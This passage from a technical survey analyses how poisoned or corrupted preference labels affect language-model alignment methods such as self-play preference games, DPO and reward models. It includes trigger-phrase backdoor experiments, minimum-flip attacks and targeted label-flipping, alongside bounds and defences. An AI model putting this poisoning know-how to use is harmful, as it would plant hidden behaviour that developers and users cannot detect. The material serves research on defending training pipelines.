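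*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) studies the case where the best option depends on the context, just as the best response depends on the prompt. It also reviews earlier work on contextual bandits with numerical rewards, including a proof that in the linear case the added regret must be at least proportional to C, even when C is known. The same rate appears with rewards and with comparisons, so it can't be attributed to the preference game.

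Protecting against corrupted labels can reduce performance when the labels are clean. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (2024) analyses a dueling-bandit method with a setting α between 0 and 0.25. The method tolerates more corruption when α is lower, but even without corruption, its regret over T rounds can be of order T^(1 − α) or more. For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 1,000 at α = 0.25 and 4,000 at α = 0.1.

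The short proof for self-play gives a similar bound. Suppose corruption changes the margins by at most c_t in round t, that the reported margins are otherwise exact, and that C is the sum of the c_t. SPO's reported loss against itself is still zero, so in total no policy beats it by more than Reg(T) on the reported margins or by more than Reg(T) + C on the true ones. The true margin of any rival over the average policy is therefore at most

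(Reg(T) + C)/T.

If an adversary can corrupt only 1% of the rounds, the added loss is at most 0.02, even if every margin in those rounds changes by the maximum of 2. This limit helps only when raters supply fresh labels throughout training. If the developer collects the labels once and reuses them in every round, each c_t equals δ, and the formula becomes the majority-loss bound.

Swamy and colleagues extend their proof to rounds with only one freshly labeled comparison by dividing the result by the probability of the response, so that rare responses are not underestimated. A false label about a response with probability 1% then counts 100 times as much in that round as it would without the division. Such responses appear rarely, so the average is still correct, but the updates become much more erratic.

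### Self-play for language models

Developers who apply self-play to language models often replace live raters with a preference model trained on a fixed data set. Random errors in that data set become fixed errors in the model. If the model wrongly ranks z above y, it makes the same error in every round, and longer training brings the policy closer to the equilibrium of the wrong preferences.

Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), who include two of SPO's designers, point out in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* that reward models and preference models are both unreliable on responses unlike those in their training data, and that optimisation can lead the policy towards the responses they misjudge. They propose training objectives based on worst-case assumptions where the preference data are inconclusive.

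The robust version of the preference game by Ahmed and colleagues is also designed for the worst case. It limits changes to the preference matrix by capping the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences for each pair. Turning a 52–48 majority into a tie adds only about 0.0008 to this sum, while a 20% error rate on a 90–10 pair, which leaves it at 74–26, adds about 0.10. The worst-case matrix can therefore concentrate its changes on narrow majorities, where small changes matter most, whereas random errors do this only by chance. In a test with several groups of annotators, where the task was to pick the best continuation of a film review, the robust policy beat the ordinary game policy under most of the altered preference matrices.

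## Deliberate poisoning when preferences are learned from data

In most of the earlier examples, the developer fills in the preference matrix by counting labels, so a false label changes only one entry. A language model can produce far too many responses for this, so a developer who uses a Nash-style method usually trains a preference model on the labels and uses its predictions as the payoffs of the game. A false label can then change the predictions for pairs that no rater compared.

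### How one false label spreads

Suppose the preference model describes each pair of responses by a list of numerical features ψ(y,z), with ψ(z,y) = −ψ(y,z). It predicts P(y≻z) = σ(w·ψ(y,z)), where w is a list of learned weights. For a label that prefers y to z, the training loss is −log σ(w·ψ), and its gradient is −(1 − σ(w·ψ))ψ. If a poisoner flips the label, the gradient becomes σ(w·ψ)ψ. The difference is ψ(y,z), whatever the weights are. After one training step with learning rate η, the flip has therefore lowered the predicted log-odds that y′ beats z′ by

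η·ψ(y,z)·ψ(y′,z′).

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes the same observation about DPO with log-linear policies, in which each response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant. Flipping one label shifts the gradient by a vector that does not depend on the current policy.

How far the effect spreads depends on which pairs share features. The table gives the effect of one flip on other pairs as a fraction of its effect on the flipped pair.

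| Model | Pair sharing one response | Pair sharing neither |
|---|---|---|
| A separate weight for each pair | 0 | 0 |
| A separate score for each response | ½ | 0 |
| Features shared across responses | depends on similarity | depends on similarity |

The first row is the counted table, and the second is Bradley-Terry fitting with a free score for every response. Practical reward models and preference models belong in the third row. If false labels favour confident answers without sources on history prompts, either model may also favour such answers on medical prompts, because the pairs differ in similar ways. The formula describes a single step with fixed features, while a neural network's features also change during training. But it shows that the game's separation between pairs comes from the table, and a learned model might not preserve it.

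### What a single score adds and removes

A reward model is the special case in which ψ(y,z) = φ(y) − φ(z), where φ describes a single response. The predicted log-odds of a over b and of b over c must then add up to those of a over c. Because of this constraint, a poisoner can use false a–c labels to put b ahead of a, as in the earlier examples. Honest labels on other pairs can also correct a false one for the same reason.

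Suppose a beats c in 90 of 100 comparisons, b beats c in 50 of 100, and the only comparison between a and b is falsely labeled as a win for b. A table of observed win rates puts the probability that a beats b at 0. Bradley-Terry fitting puts it at 89%, compared with 90% without the false label, because the 200 honest labels almost completely outweigh the false one.

A pairwise model can learn the false result as an exception, or learn a cycle that exists only in the poisoned labels, though it might not, because shared features also make it generalise from the honest comparisons. A scalar reward has to fit all the comparisons with a single ranking, so the honest ones necessarily counteract the false one, but this also erases real cycles. None of the experiments below measures how much protection a pairwise model loses compared with a scalar reward.

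### The pairs that training reaches

During self-play, the current policy determines which pairs of responses the preference model compares. Labels on responses the policy rarely gives have little effect at first, but false labels can make those responses more common.

Suppose poisoned labels lead the model to predict that a response y beats every other response 60% of the time and that the others tie with each other. The starting policy gives y once in a million answers, so almost none of the early comparisons involve it. If training uses Hedge with a learning rate of 0.1, each round multiplies the odds of y by exp(0.1 × 0.2). After about 691 rounds, the poisoned preference has raised y to half of the policy's answers, and three-quarters of the pairs the policy produces include y.

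Preference-game training and score fitting both depend on the penalty to keep a rare response y rare when false labels favour it. With τ = 0.1 and the starting policy as the reference, the equilibrium policy gives y only about 2.7 times in a million. The developer would have to lower τ to about 0.007 for y to make up half the answers. Under score fitting with the same false preference, y makes up half the answers when β is about 0.03.

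It also helps if honest raters keep comparing the policy's current responses. They will see y more often as it becomes more common, and their labels will correct the model. A fixed data set provides no new evidence about y.

### Experiments with poisoned preference data

Researchers have poisoned preference data in experiments since at least 2023. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) cites early demonstrations by Wang et al., who manipulated labels, and by Rando and Tramèr, who planted hidden behaviour in language models. Baumgärtner et al. followed in 2024 with attacks that add new preference pairs.

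*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open-weight models, mostly with DPO. One attack altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a data set about helpful and harmless answers, to make the model mention a chosen company or political topic when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. Averaged over four targets, the share of triggered answers that mentioned the target rose by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 in the most vulnerable. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost normally. Larger models were more resistant in some model families and less so in others.

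In a second attack, Fu and colleagues altered 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, which rates answers on several qualities, to make the model's answers worse on one of those qualities when the trigger appeared. The damage depended heavily on which quality they targeted. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on an automatic scale, but honesty never fell by more than 12.

The poison also affected prompts unlike those in the altered data. In one test, the altered pairs contained the year 2024 or 2025, and the clean pairs contained 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 on prompts with the clean years and 27 on prompts with the poisoned years. It was 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in the training data.

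Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the pairs from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly with that share. Their fitted lines suggest that very small shares have little effect, contrary to their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large one. If the logarithms are natural, even the steepest line implies that poisoning 0.1% of the pairs raises the frequency by only about 20%, so a rarely mentioned target would still be rarely mentioned.

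These models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer work also finds that models trained with DPO learn poisoned preferences. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models on HH-RLHF with 10% of the pairs poisoned to make the models express a negative view of AI on related prompts. Both models learned the attacker's preference on nearly all the poisoned pairs, and the behaviour also became more common on new prompts. Their benchmark results still improved during training, so a developer who checked only those could have missed the attack.

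Attacks could work with smaller poisoned shares than those used in such experiments. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the minimum number of label flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Its method can reduce the number of flips in an existing attack while producing the same reward function.

### The closest comparison between training methods

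Fu and colleagues also ran one attack on Llama-2-7b under five training methods. The attack had two versions, meant to make answers either less helpful or less harmless when the trigger appeared. The table averages the two.

| Method | Loss of quality with the trigger | Change in quality without it |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
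| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO reduced the attack's effect by about a quarter compared with DPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because IPO overfits less. Its linear payoff, which it shares with the preference game, limits the influence of near-unanimous pairs and may have helped. But IPO's behaviour without the trigger changed nearly twice as much as DPO's, so either the poisoning affected it more widely or its training was less stable. IPO also does not train towards the game's equilibrium unless it draws its comparisons from the current policy. One model and one data set are too little evidence to extend the result to Nash-style training.

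None of these studies trains a Nash-style method and a Bradley-Terry method on the same poisoned labels, so they provide no direct experimental evidence that preference games resist poisoning better in language models. A fair comparison would need both methods to move the policy equally far on clean data, because a stronger penalty can make either method look resistant. It would also need to include false labels on pairs that the trained policy often produces, where the preference game is most vulnerable.

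### How many samples an attacker needs

In a 2025 paper, Nika and colleagues mathematically compare reward-based training and DPO when an attacker adds preference samples to a data set to bring the trained policy within a set distance of a target. They assume the attacker knows the training method and can find response pairs with any required difference in features. They also assume that rewards are linear in the features and that policies are log-linear.

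Let D be the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference policy, and let λ be the strength of a quadratic penalty on the learned weights. If there are no honest data and the attacker needs a close match, poisoning DPO takes about

3.6·λ·D²

samples. A target twice as far from the reference takes four times as many. For reward-based training with a penalty for leaving the reference policy, about 3.6·λ·R² samples are enough, where R is the size of the reward weights that produce the target policy.

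Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to reward-based training as the target moves further from the reference. But R usually grows with D. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, the policy formula gives R = βD, so without honest data DPO takes about 1/β² times as many samples as reward-based training at any distance, or about 100 times as many at β = 0.1. The difference comes entirely from the penalty λ, which applies to the policy's weights in DPO and to the reward's weights in reward-based training. Multiplying DPO's λ by β² would make the two training problems identical.

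Honest data also limit the comparison, because the lower bound for DPO subtracts the number of honest samples and is uninformative when that number exceeds 3.6·λ·D². With 160,000 honest pairs and λ = 1, the bound is informative only if D is more than about 211. The result does not show that DPO is safer on a large data set, and it does not cover preference games.

### What the corruption bounds guarantee

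Other research studies how good a policy a developer can guarantee when an adversary has changed a share ε of the samples. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) covers the case of a single reward. The adversary sees the whole data set first and can change both the labels and the compared behaviour. The developer fits the reward while discarding suspicious samples, builds a set of plausible rewards around that estimate, and chooses a policy that does well under the worst of them.

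The guarantee depends on coverage, which is how well the data represent the features that matter. If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the policy falls short of the best one by an amount at most of order ε^(1−o(1)), which is nearly proportional to the corrupted share ε. Under weaker coverage conditions, the bound is of order √ε or ε^(1/4). Cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% lowers the first bound by a factor of about six, the second by 3.2 and the third by 1.8.

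*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to games with n agents. It bounds the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy. With full coverage, the bound is of order n·ε^(1−o(1)), plus a term that shrinks as the data set grows. With weaker coverage, it is of order n·√ε, plus terms that shrink with more data and more training steps.

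The corrupted share therefore enters these bounds in the same way for an equilibrium as for a single policy, so the theorems give no reason to think that looking for an equilibrium makes poisoning less effective. They also concern a different game from the one in Nash-style training. In the game they cover, several agents act in a shared environment, and each has its own Bradley-Terry reward and its own label on every sample. The preference game has one population of raters, no assumed reward, and two players with exactly opposed interests. Finding an equilibrium among many agents can take an impractical amount of computation, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster method for a looser kind of equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games such as the preference game do not have that difficulty.

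*SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers the preference game. Its method first fits a preference model to the labels and then runs self-play on prompts without labels, so corruption enters only in the first step. In its corruption model, each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary bad distribution instead of an honest rater. This adversary is weaker than one who inspects the data and picks the most useful labels to change.

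| Work | What the developer learns | What the data cover | How the bound depends on corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | best policy for one reward | all feature directions | ε^(1−o(1)) |
| Mandal and colleagues | best policy for one reward | less than all directions | √ε or ε^(1/4) |
| Nika and colleagues | equilibrium of n agents | all feature directions | n·ε^(1−o(1)) |
| Nika and colleagues | equilibrium of n agents | the equilibrium and one-agent deviations | n·√ε |
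| Zhou and colleagues | good policy for one reward | the policy used for comparison | √α |
| Zhou and colleagues | equilibrium of the preference game | policies within a set distance of the reference | √α |

The last two rows leave out other factors that differ between the two methods. The Bradley-Terry bound contains exp(2R), where R is now the largest possible reward. If the best response beats the worst in 99% of comparisons, R is at least log 99, and the factor is at least 9,801. This factor arises because the developer must convert win rates back into rewards, which magnifies errors in near-certain preferences. The preference game uses win rates directly, so its bound has no such factor. Instead, its bound grows with the allowed distance from the reference policy and the number of candidate policies.

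These are upper limits on different kinds of loss, so they cannot be used to tell which method does better in practice. Zhou and colleagues believe a closer analysis could improve the square-root dependence on α, and Nika and colleagues leave open whether √ε is the best possible under weaker coverage.

### Why an equilibrium needs more data

Suppose raters have compared only a and b, and a wins by 60 to 40. Nobody has compared either response with c, so the labels are the same whether c would beat both by 60 to 40 or lose to both by the same margin. A policy that gives c with probability q and a otherwise loses to c by 0.2(1 − q) in the first case and to a by 0.2q in the second. No choice of q guarantees a loss smaller than 0.1.

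With a single reward, a developer can avoid the problem by guaranteeing only that the trained policy is nearly as good as some policy that the data cover. If the developer treats unfamiliar responses as bad, the policy stays with a, however good c really is. But an equilibrium policy has to hold up against every rival, including c.

To confirm that always answering *a* is an equilibrium, the developer needs data comparing *a* with every other response, but not data comparing those other responses with one another. Nika and colleagues call this unilateral coverage and cite proofs that it is necessary and sufficient for useful guarantees in zero-sum games. Data about the equilibrium policy alone provide no such guarantees. Zhou and colleagues cite a similar impossibility result for general preferences.

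This requirement also gives a poisoner more places to attack. Suppose 10,000 labels compare *a* with 99 rivals, about 101 labels per rival. An adversary who can change 1% of the labels can flip 100, almost all of those on one pair. If the developer uses a counted table, *a* then loses almost every comparison with that rival and is no longer an equilibrium.

The bounds can be better than this only because the features are shared, so honest labels about other rivals also provide evidence about the poisoned pair. Shared features also spread the effect of false labels to other pairs. Under full coverage, the bounds grow roughly with ε/ξ, where ξ measures the amount of data in the least-covered direction. In a table of 100 responses with no shared features, each of the 4,950 pairs is its own direction, so ξ is at most 1/4,950. An adversary with 0.02% of the labels can then make ε/ξ about 1, which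 makes a bound of this kind useless.

The choice of pairs also matters here. A preference model can have a mean squared error of 0.01 on its training distribution and still be completely wrong on 1% of pairs. If self-play leads the policy to those pairs, the small average error does not protect it. This is why the bound for the preference game grows as the policy moves away from the responses in the data.

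### Robust losses

Some defences change the training loss so that suspicious labels count for less. Mandal and colleagues use trimmed maximum likelihood, which alternates between fitting the reward to the labels it has kept and selecting, from all the labels, the fraction 1 − ε that the new reward fits best. This can remove false labels when honest labels on similar pairs contradict them.

Trimming can worsen the effect of poisoning on an isolated pair. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer a to b, and a poisoner flips ten labels to give b a 55–45 majority. The ten worst-fitting labels all favour a, so removing them widens b's lead to 55–35. Trimming also penalises honest disagreement. If no one has tampered with a 60–40 pair, removing the worst-fitting 10% of labels turns it into 60–30 and raises the majority's share to 67%. This is a serious drawback for a training method that also works as a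 voting rule.

A loss can also limit the pull of each label, meaning how strongly it pushes on the score difference between two responses. If the model currently gives the labelled result probability p, the pull is 1 − p under the usual logarithmic loss. Zhou and colleagues instead use the squared error of the predicted probability, which makes the pull 2p(1 − p)².

| Probability the model gives to the labelled result | Pull, logarithmic loss | Pull, squared loss |
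|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

With the squared loss, a label that strongly contradicts the model has little effect on it. This helps if the model is already mostly right, but it also weakens the effect of honest labels that contradict a mistaken model. R3M, another robust loss, adds a separate correction to each label's score difference and penalises its size. This limits the label's influence but does not shrink it towards zero.

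When win rates are estimated by counting the labels on each pair, neither the logarithmic nor the squared loss protects against false labels. If 60 of the 100 labels on a pair favour b, both losses are smallest when the predicted win rate of b is 60%, however many of those labels are false. The squared loss, like trimming, can help only if there are honest labels on related pairs.

A loss designed for random label errors may also give little protection against an attacker. Fu and colleagues found that rDPO, a version of DPO for noisy labels, was almost as vulnerable as DPO.

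*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defence that removes the pairs that would do the most damage if flipped, or gives them less weight, without trying to identify false labels. In log-linear DPO, the size of the gradient shift from a flip depends only on how much the two responses' features differ, so the developer can find these pairs before training. Given an upper limit K on the number of flips, the method selects the K pairs with the largest possible shift. The same calculation would work for a pairwise preference model with fixed features, because a flip shifts its gradient by ψ(y,z).

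They tested the method on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a data set of ranked online answers, and flipped 30% of the labels. When the attack targeted the pairs with the largest possible shifts, removing those pairs reduced the divergence from the policy trained on clean labels from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular policy, removing pairs helped much less, lowering the divergence from 0.130 with a quadratic penalty alone to 0.118 with both.

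Yang and colleagues describe the 30% share as a severe stress test. With fewer flips, discarding honest information as part of the defence can do more harm than the attack. If the developer sets K too low, the guarantee does not apply, and if K is too high, the method discards more honest data than necessary. The main experiments trained simple policies on fixed text features, and extending the guarantees to the networks inside language models remains an open problem.
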